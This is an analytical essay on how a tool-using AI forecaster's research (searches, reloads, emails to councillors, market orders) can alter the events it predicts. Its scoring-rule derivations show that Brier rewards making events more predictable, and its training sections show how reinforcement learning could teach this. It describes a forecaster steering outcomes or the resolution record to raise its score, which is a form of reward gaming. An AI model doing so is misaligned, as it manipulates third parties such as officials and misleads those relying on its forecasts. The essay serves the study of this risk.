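# How an AI forecaster's research can change the event it is forecasting

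## What a tool-using forecaster does, and where it touches the world

A tool-using forecaster is a language model that calls tools, most often a web search, before it states a probability for a future event. Finance firms, academics and hobbyists use such systems to forecast elections, court decisions and share prices. During its research, the system sends queries to search engines and requests pages from web servers. If it has the tools, it may also message people or place orders on an exchange. Any of these actions can in principle alter the event being forecast, even if nobody reads the forecast.

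Economists have written since the 1950s about a related problem, where publishing a forecast changes people's behaviour. For example, a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. An AI forecaster's research can influence events even before there is a forecast to publish.

### One run, from question to score

Suppose an AI forecaster is asked in early March, "Will the city council vote to close the bridge by 31 March?" The council has nine members. A question's resolution source is the page, price, count or official statement that decides how it settles. Here it is the minutes on the council's website.

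The forecaster starts with the text of the question. It searches for "bridge closure council vote", opens two of the news stories, and finds that an engineer's report is due on 20 March, so it searches for the report, then visits the council's own page for the agenda. After several rounds of searching and reading, it gives a probability, say 0.7. At the end of the month, someone reads the minutes and resolves the question as yes or no, and the forecast is scored.

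Real systems work in much the same way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that takes up to ten steps per run. At each step the model chooses to search the web, summarise the results, fetch a particular address, query a data source, or submit a forecast. The scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the model, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then writes down a revised probability with the evidence for and against. The default is five runs per question, so a single question can generate dozens of requests. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents research the same question separately, and each agent bases its queries on what its earlier ones returned. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches before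 the system produces its final forecast.

Builders go to this trouble because thin research produces bad forecasts. *One Shot Is Not Enough*, a post by the maker of a bot that competes on the forecasting site Metaculus, describes one such forecast, on whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases before 1 May 2026. After one round of searches, the bot spread the court's yearly total evenly over the weeks and answered 76.4%. The builder reckoned that a careful forecaster would have checked the court's own lists first, noticed that such grants are seasonal, and said 10 to 15%. With two weeks left, the court had granted three. The builder then gave the bot a loop of thought, action and observation that runs until the bot has addressed its list of uncertainties or used up its steps. Checking the official source first is sound practice, but that source is often also the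 one used to resolve the question.

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that the council will vote to close the bridge scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7. If it states 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it exaggerates to 0.9, its expected score is 0.25, which is worse, and every other number is also worse than 0.7. A scoring rule is called proper when stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) says that meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s. Someone forecasting tomorrow's rain can safely assume that the forecast doesn't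 affect the outcome, but the assumption is still necessary. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy stated the condition that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event".

### Four research actions on the bridge question

**A web search** sends the query to the search company, which may log it. No councillor sees it. The query could affect the vote only if it added to a total that people look at, such as a list of rising searches, and a local editor ran another story about the bridge because of that list. One query won't do that, but a few thousand forecasters all searching for the same small town's bridge in the same week conceivably could. Either way, the searches don't change the council's minutes, and they don't change any market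 price unless traders follow search trends.

**Repeated visits to the council's page.** Suppose the forecaster reloads the agenda forty times in a week to catch any change. These visits may appear in the site's visitor statistics. A clerk who notices the jump might tell the chair that residents are worried about the bridge, and the chair might move the item up the agenda. Heavy automated traffic can also slow a small site or take it down. If this delays the minutes from 30 March to 2 April, a question that depends on what the page shows by the deadline could settle as no, even though the council voted for closure.

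**An email to a councillor** reaches someone with one of the nine votes. A researcher could reasonably ask her, "Do you expect to vote for closure, and what would change your mind?" If she is undecided, the email may also lead her to read the engineer's report, talk to a colleague, or give an answer that she later feels bound to keep. Hers is the deciding vote if the other eight members are split four to four. She might also ask the clerk to clear up an ambiguous line in the minutes, or mention the exchange to someone who trades on the forecasting question.

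**An order on a prediction market.** A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents corresponds to roughly a 62% chance. The forecaster might buy a hundred contracts simply to learn how firmly the other traders hold their view. The exchange and the sellers receive the order. If few people are selling, the order may raise the price to 68 cents, a change called its price impact. The order can affect the vote only if a councillor, or a reporter whom councillors read, is watching the market. Other forecasters do watch it. Murphy's scaffold puts the market price into the model's prompt as a starting point, so a second copy of a trading forecaster could mistake the first copy's order for the opinion of the crowd.

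Murphy's system has tools for searching and visiting pages, but none for sending mail or placing orders. An agent would need wider permissions to do those things, and its designers decide how much permission to give it.

### The event, the record and the audience

These examples involve three different kinds of effect. An email that changes a councillor's mind affects whether the bridge closes, which is the event being forecast. A crashed website changes the record used to settle the question, and therefore everyone's score, but doesn't affect traffic over the bridge. A market order may change neither the event nor the record, and affect only what other forecasters see.

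*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a case of that last kind. In 2017 an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, 30% to 26%, in Michigan's 2018 Senate race. The next day, more than a year before the election, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election on the market PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing at 70. The poll was apparently a fake. It is unclear whether its makers meant to profit, and one political scientist thought their main motive was trolling the press.

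Sometimes the record a forecaster consults is itself the event it is forecasting. Murphy traces one agent's run on the question "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" After its first search, the agent estimated a probability of 0.05. It then fetched a page from worldatlas.com itself and raised its estimate to 0.65. It finally submitted 0.28, and the answer was no. Murphy was testing the agent on questions that had already settled, so the visit could not affect the outcome. If the question had still been open, the same request would have reached the server of the company that was deciding what to put on its map. One visit is unlikely to have swayed anyone there, but the agent went to the site of the company that controlled the outcome because the best evidence was there.

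### Two paths to the same vote

The research route is the causal path from a research action to the event. It runs from the forecaster's search, visit, message or order, through whoever receives it, to the vote. The forecast route starts later, with the stated probability, and runs through the people who read it to the vote. For example, a newspaper prints "90% chance of closure", shopkeepers near the bridge protest, and the council backs down.

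Boeken and colleagues model the forecast route as an arrow from the forecast to the outcome. In one example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases down. If the health agency had not shared that forecast with anyone, there would have been no arrow. Withholding the bridge forecast would not remove the research route, because the councillor read her email a week ago.

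A market order is a research action if the forecaster places it to gather information before giving its probability. Any effects of the resulting price change then belong to the research route, even though a trade also expresses an opinion and other people read the price.

### Accident and choice

In the bridge example, the forecaster wrote to the councillor to find something out, and if she changed her mind, that was unintended. A forecaster could also send the email because it would benefit if she changed her mind.

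Sending the email could improve the forecaster's score. If the true chance of closure is 0.7, an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21. If the email raises that chance to 0.9 and the forecaster honestly states 0.9, its expected score improves to 0.09. The Brier rule rewards it for stating the true chance, as designed, but does nothing to discourage it from making the event easier to predict. An email that only revealed how the councillor already meant to vote could improve the score by just as much, so a good score is no evidence that the research didn't influence the event.

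Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a company's internal market on whether a product will ship on time may give employees a reason to sabotage the product. An employee who does this acts deliberately, but a language model may influence an outcome to improve its score without anything like a plan. Sempere and Lawsen note that a bad incentive can affect people on forecasting platforms through conscious choice, through selection (those who happen to follow it rise to the top), or through learning from their scores. Developers train models in much the same way, through selection and learning from scores. So "chosen" influence here means influence that occurs because it improves the score, whether it comes from the model's reasoning or from its training.

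*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar distinction. It proposes a predictor that can forecast the effects of its own outputs but has no stake in which effects occur, and it tries to achieve this by keeping downstream consequences out of the training signal. That would remove the motive to influence events, but the predictor could still influence them by accident, and such accidents are hard to classify. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) treats any report that departs from the true probability as manipulation, but concedes that an expert who changes the probability whatever they predict has, strictly speaking, "no choice but to manipulate the world". A forecaster that would disturb the council with any inquiry is in much the same position, except that it can decline to inquire.

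### Which questions are exposed

Most research actions on most questions do not affect the outcome. Searching for next month's inflation figure will not change prices, and loading a polling page will not change the result of a national election. Research also cannot change the outcome of questions that have already been settled, which developers use for much of their testing. The concern is with a minority of live questions, which can be identified by a few features.

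The most obvious is a small number of decision-makers. In September 2026, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, announced that they would presume a contract is open to manipulation if it depends on whether a named person says certain words, attends an event or meets someone (Randall, 2026, *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct*). An exchange that wants to list such a contract must argue otherwise. Weeks earlier, the agency had settled a case against the former congressman George Santos, who traded on his own attendance at the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements to move the price. He gave up about $17,570 in profits and paid a $17,500 penalty. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* summarises another advisory,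 which applies the same concern to small groups such as the officials at a sports match.

Santos could decide the outcome himself, which no forecasting model can do. The September advisory tells staff to weigh four factors, and one is more relevant to forecasters: whether outsiders could put pressure on the person through social engineering, inducements or public campaigns. A polite email from a forecaster is none of these, but it is also a way for an outsider to reach that person. The other factors are the person's legal or professional obligations, how much independent verification and public scrutiny there is, and the exchange's own controls.

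Because of those obligations, counting the people who decide an event is not enough to judge whether a forecaster's research could change it. The Supreme Court question in *One Shot Is Not Enough* and the bridge question each depend on nine people. But unlike councillors, who routinely answer strangers' emails, justices do not answer them about pending petitions.

Another warning sign is a question that depends on a small count. If the bridge question had been "Will the council's consultation page get 1,000 visits by 31 March?", forty reloads would supply 4% of the visits needed. Alur and colleagues mention that Metaculus's AI benchmark has included similar questions about podcast rankings, and a ranking that counts plays could include the forecaster's own.

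In a thin market, even a modest order can move the price because it uses up the few offers on the other side. This matters most when the price also resolves the question, such as whether a small company's shares will close above some level. Relying on a single resolution source also makes a question easier to disrupt. If the bridge question settles on the council's minutes alone, one outage or one clerk's correction can decide it. Accepting reports from two newspapers as well would leave two other accounts of the vote if a forecaster crashed the council's website.

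## A formal comparison of research actions and published forecasts

Two small models show how the forecast route and the research route differ. Each has one yes-or-no event, such as the bridge vote, and a forecaster that tries to minimize its expected Brier score. The event's probability depends on the published number on the forecast route, and on the forecaster's earlier research on the research route. Trying to minimize the score can give the forecaster a reason to publish a false probability in the first model. In the second, it can give the forecaster a reason to change the event and then report the new probability truthfully.

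### When the published forecast moves the event

Suppose the local newspaper prints the forecast, and a few councillors like to vote with the winning side. Call the printed forecast p and the resulting probability of closure φ(p). In this example φ(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so a printed forecast of 0 leaves a 20% chance of closure, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 70%. The only forecast that matches the probability it brings about is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

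The forecaster loses (1 − p)² if the council votes for closure and p² if it doesn't. Its expected loss is therefore

φ(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − φ(p))p² = φ(p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The expected loss grows with p, so the best forecast is 0. Its expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast of 0.4, even though the bridge closes one time in five when the forecast is 0.

A formula that Boeken and colleagues use shows where the reduction in expected loss comes from. If the event's true probability is q, the expected Brier loss from stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second is the event's own uncertainty, which remains even when the forecaster honestly reports q.

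| Printed forecast | True probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Stating 0 instead of 0.4 increases the forecaster's inaccuracy by 0.04 and reduces uncertainty by 0.08. Boeken and colleagues describe the forecaster in a similar case as manipulating "towards easier problems".

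The bridge example fits a model that Alan Chan calls "drift" in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The event starts with some probability (0.4 in the example), and a forecast moves it part of the way (here half) towards the stated number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts don't influence the event, only reporting the true belief gets the best expected score. Chan proves that in the drift model, under every strictly proper rule that treats yes and no alike, some slightly dishonest report gets a better expected score than the honest one, unless the starting probability is exactly 0.5 or the event is already certain.

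A forecast of 0.39, for example, lowers the true probability to 0.395, so it is off by 0.005 and its inaccuracy is 0.000025. The event's uncertainty falls by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much. For small lies, inaccuracy grows with the square of the size of the lie, while the effect on the event grows in proportion to that size.

Penalties for lying have the same problem. Chan adds audits, with an expected fine that grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the starting probability. Such a fine is negligible for small lies, so no fine, however large, makes the forecaster completely honest, though a large enough fine does shrink the lie. If the expected fine in the bridge example is k/2 times the squared gap, the best forecast under Chan's formula is 0.4 − 0.1/k. The forecaster states 0.3 when k = 1 and 0.39 when k = 10. If k is 0.25 or less, it still states 0.

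Chan also studies "reversion", where a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay home on election day. Forecasters don't report honestly there either. In Chan's simulations, they overstate the probability of likely events under drift and understate it under reversion, so a reader who doesn't know which influence is at work can't correct for the bias.

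*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) allows the forecast to influence the event in almost any way. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the forecaster's belief once the forecast is published, like 0.4 in the bridge example. For every strictly proper scoring rule, another report can score better than the only fixed point, even when the forecast influences the event only weakly. If the relation between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost surely not a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

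They also bound the error. Under the Brier score, if each percentage point added to the forecast moves the event's probability by at most half a point, the highest-scoring forecast can be off by at most 25 points. The bridge forecast is off by 20. Even a very weak incentive can produce a large error. If the bridge's fixed point were 49% instead, the forecaster would still do best to state 0%, and the true probability would be 24.5%, but its expected score would be only about 0.005 better than if it had stated 49%.

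Some situations have several fixed points. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers withdraw their money from a bank according to the forecast probability of a bank run, and any of the forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% would prove correct if published. A forecaster restricted to these three would have an expected Brier loss of 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. It would avoid 60%, but the score would give it no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run would be nine times as likely if it published 90%.

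For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. Under these rules, accuracy counts far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained under one might forecast much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can give the guarantee. In their simulations of events with five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated forms of influence, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

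### When the research moves the event

Now suppose the newspaper prints nothing, but the forecaster has done some research. Let a be its action, such as a search or an email, and o be what it observes afterwards, such as a news story or a reply. Given a and o, the event has probability π(a, o), which the forecaster's report does not affect.

If the forecaster now states p, its expected loss is (p − π)² + π(1 − π). The action is over, so the forecaster can no longer change π. It can only reduce the inaccuracy, (p − π)², which is zero when p = π. Honest reporting is therefore optimal after every action and observation, including an email that swung the vote, so the score can distort only the choice of action.

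The nearest precedent is *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014), in which people forecast something they control themselves. In one example, a worker says today whether she will take a photograph tomorrow by day or at night, and earns a bonus for an accurate forecast. She prefers daytime if it is sunny and night if it rains, and has no preference if it is cloudy. Her chance of working by day is 80% if she plans to toss a coin when it is cloudy, and 90% if she plans always to work by day when it is cloudy. She likes the two plans equally, but the second earns her a larger bonus because it makes her easier to predict.

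Oka and colleagues prove that the worker does best to declare her plan truthfully, whatever plan she commits to. But the bonus changes which plan she chooses, and it can even lead her to choose a time she would otherwise like less. They call the resulting cost "efficiency loss" and show that it can't exceed the maximum bonus. A tool-using forecaster doesn't cast the council's votes, so its control over the event is much weaker than the worker's, but the score affects its choices in the same way.

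None of these works splits the benefit of a research action into what the forecaster learned and what it changed. The derivation below is original, though every step is standard. Let m₀ be the event's probability if the forecaster does nothing, and mₐ its probability if the forecaster takes action a. Since mₐ is the average of π over everything the forecaster might observe, the expected loss of an honest forecaster that takes action a is

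average of π(1 − π) = mₐ − average of π² = mₐ(1 − mₐ) − Var(π),

where Var(π) is the variance of π, a measure of how far the forecaster's final probabilities spread around their average. This is the law of total variance applied to a yes-or-no event: the overall uncertainty mₐ(1 − mₐ) equals the uncertainty that remains after the observation plus the part that the observation removes. A forecaster that does nothing states m₀ and expects to lose m₀(1 − m₀). The gain from acting is the difference:

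gain = [m₀(1 − m₀) − mₐ(1 − mₐ)] + Var(π).

The part in square brackets is the influence gain. It comes from changing the event's probability and is zero if mₐ = m₀. Var(π) is the information gain, which comes from learning about the event and is never negative.

Take a bridge vote that starts at m₀ = 0.5, so that doing nothing costs 0.25, and compare three actions.

**A search** turns up the engineer's report. If the report is critical of the bridge, the forecaster's probability of closure rises to 0.7. Otherwise, it falls to 0.3. The two results are equally likely, so the average probability is still 0.5, and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The forecaster therefore gains 0.04, and the whole gain comes from information.

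The forecaster emails an undecided councillor, who doesn't reply but reads the report because of the email. This raises the probability of closure to 0.8. The forecaster knows its emails have this effect, so it states 0.8, for an expected loss of 0.16. Its gain of 0.09 comes entirely from influence, because it has observed nothing.

**An email that gets a reply** has the same average effect on the vote, but the forecaster also learns from the reply. With probability 0.75 the reply is encouraging and the chance of closure is 0.9, and with probability 0.25 it is lukewarm and the chance is 0.5. The average chance is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and its variance across the two replies is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. The forecaster gains 0.12, with 0.09 from influence and 0.03 from information.

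| Action | Average probability | Expected loss | Influence gain | Information gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Email, no reply | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Email with reply | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

A forecaster whose only goal is to learn about the vote would choose the search (0.04) over the email with a reply (0.03). A forecaster whose goal is the best Brier score would send the email, which is worth three times as much. Both would report their true beliefs.

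### What the score favours

The influence gain can also be written as (mₐ − m₀)(mₐ + m₀ − 1), which is positive exactly when the action moves the event's probability further from one half. It can be negative, for example if the probability of closure starts at 0.9 and the forecaster's email raises doubts that lower it to 0.6. Uncertainty then rises from 0.09 to 0.24, and the influence gain is −0.15. A forecaster that foresaw this would send the email only if it expected to learn enough from the reply to offset this loss. Most accidental influence has no particular tendency to make events more predictable, so we have no reason to expect it to improve the score.

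The influence gain is also a poor measure of the size of the influence. An email that raises the probability of closure from 0.3 to 0.7 makes an unlikely event likely, but its influence gain is zero. Small changes in probability affect the gain most when the event is already very likely or very unlikely. Moving an event from 0.90 to 0.91 gains 0.0081, while moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 gains only 0.0001. A forecaster that can influence events only slightly would therefore gain most by making likely events a little likelier or unlikely ones a little less likely.

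The forecaster also gains from influencing an event only if it would otherwise remain uncertain about the outcome. If it can wait for the minutes and read the result before it answers, its loss is zero whether closure had a 50% or an 80% chance, so it gains nothing by emailing the councillor. The incentive to influence an event is therefore a problem mainly for forecasts made well before the outcome, when the best evidence isn't yet available.

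Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove this incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard theorem that every proper rule corresponds to a convex function G, where G(q) is an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has probability q. For any such rule, the influence gain is G(mₐ) − G(m₀), and the information gain is the average of G(π) minus G(mₐ). Every influence gain would be zero only if G were constant, which is impossible for a strictly proper rule because its G is strictly convex.

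Work on scoring rules that encourage research usually leaves out the possibility that the research influences the event. For example, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) examines which proper rules best motivate an agent to spend resources on a signal that refines its belief, and shows that the quadratic rule (of which the Brier score is a version) can be far from the best. If a signal only refines beliefs, a stronger reward for obtaining it does no harm. The councillor's reply refines the forecaster's belief, but the forecaster has to send an email to get it, and that email may change her vote.

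The split between the two gains has a weakness, because mₐ is an average and an action can change votes without changing the average. Suppose the councillor would have decided on the day, as if by tossing a coin. The email makes her decide at once, and she replies with her decision, which is equally likely to be yes or no. The average stays at 0.5, so the formula gives an influence gain of zero and an information gain of 0.25. Yet she had no decision to report until the email prompted her to make one, and she might have decided differently on the day. Counting this as influence would require knowing how she would have voted without the email, which can't be determined from the forecast or the score. The influence gain is best read as the part of influence that changes average outcomes, which an experiment could estimate by sending emails about some votes and not others.

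### Remedies for published forecasts

Researchers have proposed several remedies for published forecasts that change the event they predict, but these remedies work less well when the research itself changes the event. One remedy is a conditional forecast, which gives the event's probability under each decision someone might make in response. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast no longer changes what it predicts, provided it can affect the event only through that decision.

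Even a proper score can reward a false forecast when the forecast affects a decision. In the paper's example, a decision-maker picks whichever of two plans the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead to the better plan and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster accurately gives the worse plan a 25% chance but falsely gives the better plan 20%, the decision-maker picks the worse plan and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the better plan is not tried.

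The matching question on the research route would be, "What would the chance of closure have been if you had sent no email?" In the example the answer is 0.5, but once the email has gone out, nobody can check it against an outcome.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring a forecast only on its inaccuracy, by estimating the event's uncertainty and subtracting it from the loss. For the printed bridge forecast, the penalty is then zero for 0.4 and 0.04 for 0, so the honest forecast scores better. However, estimating the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and the council votes on the bridge only once. On the research route, the method would also remove the reward for research, because the search lowers the loss only by reducing the uncertainty that the method subtracts. A forecaster that does nothing and says 0.5 has zero inaccuracy, and so does one that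 searches and says 0.7 or 0.3.

A third proposal is competition. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that forecasters lose their incentive to steer a decision-maker if they compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A more predictable decision helps them all equally, so none of them gets ahead by bringing it about. A private email is different because the rivals may not know about it. Suppose two forecasters start at 0.5, and one secretly emails the councillor and states 0.8. Its expected loss is 0.16, its rival's is still 0.25, and its lead of 0.09 equals the influence gain. If the rival had known about the email, both would have stated 0.8 and neither would lead. So competition would help with influence through research only if the forecasters could see one another's research.

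### Timing, secrecy and calibration

The research has its effect, or at least sets it in motion, before the forecast is made. A correct forecast, namely π(a, o), therefore always exists on the research route, but there may be none on the forecast route. Boeken and colleagues give an extreme version of the Covid-19 case, in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the event and any other forecast lets it happen, so no forecast can be correct.

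Research also differs in timing from the manipulation that *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies. In that paper, experts report a forecast first and can then act to change the outcome. Someone who compares the forecast with later events might notice this interference. A forecaster doing research interferes before it reports, so its forecast already takes the interference into account.

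In Chan's model, if the newspaper never prints the bridge forecast, the probability stays at its starting value of 0.4, and a forecaster that reports privately does best to state 0.4. But keeping the forecast private doesn't undo any effect of an email the forecaster sent during its research. A test that gives the forecaster live questions and never publishes its answers therefore only prevents it from changing events through its forecasts.

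The forecaster may not know what its research did. Suppose it sends the email, gets no reply and still states 0.5, unaware that the chance is now 0.8. Its inaccuracy is 0.3² = 0.09 and the event's uncertainty is 0.16, for a total of 0.25. It scores no better than if it had done nothing, so it gets none of the influence gain. It is also miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over many such questions, the events this forecaster puts at 50% would happen 80% of the time, and anyone checking its record could see the mismatch.

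A forecaster that knows the effect of its emails states 0.8, and the events happen 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, even though its emails changed the outcome of three votes in every ten, on average. A calibration check would therefore pass this forecaster, while flagging one that did not realize its emails were affecting the votes.

A forecast can reflect the effect of the forecaster's research even if the forecaster doesn't recognise that effect. If the forecaster finds from past results that closure happens 80% of the time after it has sent an email, it can state 0.8 without representing the email as the cause, and training on scores could teach it to do so. Similarly, if the councillor replies that she will vote for closure, the forecaster can correctly state 0.9 while believing that she had decided long before the email.

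A forecast can also be accurate when the outcome is bad. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, cite a warning from clinical machine learning that even a correct forecast can do harm if it leads to a bad action. When a published forecast does this harm, it does so through the actions of its readers, who can at least question the forecast before they act. The councillor who received the email never saw a forecast and may not have known that she was helping to produce one.

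### Probing and steering in control theory

Engineers have long studied actions that both change a system and reveal something about it. A driver who taps the brakes on an icy road slows the car and learns how well the tyres grip. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for this subject in 1960–61. Unlike ordinary adaptive control, which uses only past observations, dual control also plans for what the controller will observe later. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

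*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes Feldbaum's account, in which a controller must both direct a system towards its goal and probe the system to direct it better in future. Bar-Shalom and Tse later asked when probing is useless. They defined a control as having no "dual effect" if it can move the system but cannot change how precisely the controller can estimate the system's state.

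*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) describes this statistically. Every control affects the average of the controller's estimate. A control with a dual effect also affects the variance and higher moments, which describe the spread and shape of the remaining uncertainty. The email with a reply does both. It raises the average probability of closure from 0.5 to 0.8, which produces the influence gain, and it lets the forecaster tell a 0.9 vote from a 0.5 vote, which produces the information gain.

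The analogy has limits. In many standard control problems, changing the average doesn't change the uncertainty. An engine can push a vehicle ten metres further without making its position any more or less certain. For a yes-or-no event, however, the average determines the overall uncertainty, so an event with probability 0.8 has uncertainty 0.16 regardless of what made it that likely. A forecaster can therefore reduce its uncertainty by steering alone, as it does with the unanswered email.

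The purposes also differ. Control theorists want the system to move, and they accept some disturbance from probing because it improves later control. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a controller whose every input causes an immediate loss and also determines how much the next measurement reveals about an unknown parameter. The controller's designers decide how to weigh that loss against the knowledge gained. The Brier score does not penalize moving the council's vote, and it rewards doing so when the vote becomes more predictable. A method that optimizes the mix of probing and steering for this score would therefore select the email with a reply.

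### Sensing actions in AI planning

Research on AI planning usually assumes that observing the world leaves it unchanged. A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and a sensing action is one it takes to find something out. Suppose a robot needs to know whether a door is open. In a common logical treatment, the robot begins with a set of possible worlds, some with the door open and some with it closed. Sensing the door rules out the worlds that don't match what the robot finds, and changes only the robot's knowledge. Logicians have proved that sensing has this property in one widely used formalism, but someone still has to decide which real actions count as sensing.

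The assumption that sensing does not change the world is nearly always right for a camera pointed at a door, and it is a good approximation for most web searches. Other actions both sense and change things. A robot that opens a drawer to see whether there is a block inside changes the drawer but not its contents, so it still finds out whether the block was there. An email asking a councillor how she will vote can sometimes change her vote.

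*Leap Before You Look*, a NASA report on a planner called PUCCINI, describes a way to handle such actions. PUCCINI's planning language distinguishes an action's sensory effects, which change what the planner knows, from its causal effects, which change the world. A goal can also be labelled "hands-off", which forbids the planner to change a given fact. With a hands-off label on the bridge vote, a planner could still search for the agenda, but it could not email a councillor if the action's description listed persuasion as a causal effect. If the description listed only receiving a reply, the planner would send the email.

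## Whether a predictor can use tools without being trained to influence events

A forecaster can get a better Brier score by sending an email that sways the bridge vote than by running a search that only finds the engineer's report. Whether a model learns to send such emails depends on how developers train it, and above all on whether the events in its training questions have already happened.

### Settled and live questions

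Developers increasingly train forecasters by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program computes a reward from the forecast and the outcome, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A common reward is one minus the Brier score, so a higher reward means a more accurate forecast. If the model searched before making a well-rewarded forecast, training reinforces the searches as well as the forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that reinforcement learning can change a forecaster's intermediate actions as well as its final answers.

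Suppose the council voted last year to close the bridge, and a developer now trains a model to predict that vote. The model may search, reload the council's page or even email a councillor, but none of these actions can change the outcome, which is yes. The model can raise its reward only by stating a probability closer to 1. The influence gain is therefore zero for every action, and training can reward research only for what the model learns from it.

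The argument holds only if the developer stored the outcome in advance. If the scoring program read the council's minutes after each attempt, a model that persuaded the clerk to alter them could still change its reward. Some developers leave even less room for influence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a 2025 project that trained a model on about 50,000 questions and supplied the news articles itself. The agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) do their research with offline tools.

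The argument fails on live questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment in which the model researches a question whose outcome nobody yet knows and then states a probability. On a scheduled later date, a program looks up the outcome and assigns the reward, which can therefore depend on how the research affected the outcome. In FutureWorld the only research actions are searches, which rarely change anything, but the same procedure with an email tool could teach a model to sway votes.

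How strongly training would encourage a model to influence events depends on the method. GRPO, a popular one, has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The council votes once, so all the attempts share one outcome. Suppose closure starts at 50% and the model emails the councillor in one of eight attempts, raising the chance to 80%. It states 0.8 in that attempt, for an expected reward of 0.84. In the other seven it states 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.75, so training reinforces the email. As with the two competing forecasters described earlier, the advantage disappears if the model also knows about the email in the other attempts and states 0.8 there. Comparing whole models on different live questions removes this protection, because a model that makes its own questions more predictable will score higher.

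Developers still have a good reason to use live questions, because a model may have read the answers to old ones during its original training on web text. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters on questions that were still open when training took place. Testing alone creates no incentive to influence events, but if the developer then keeps the version that scored best, that choice rewards any influence that improved its score.

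### A forecaster trained to search

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, combined live web searches with questions that had already resolved. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 such questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question they set a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before resolution, and the model had to forecast from information published by then. They kept only questions with at least $5,000 in trading and a market price between 10 and 90 cents at the cutoff.

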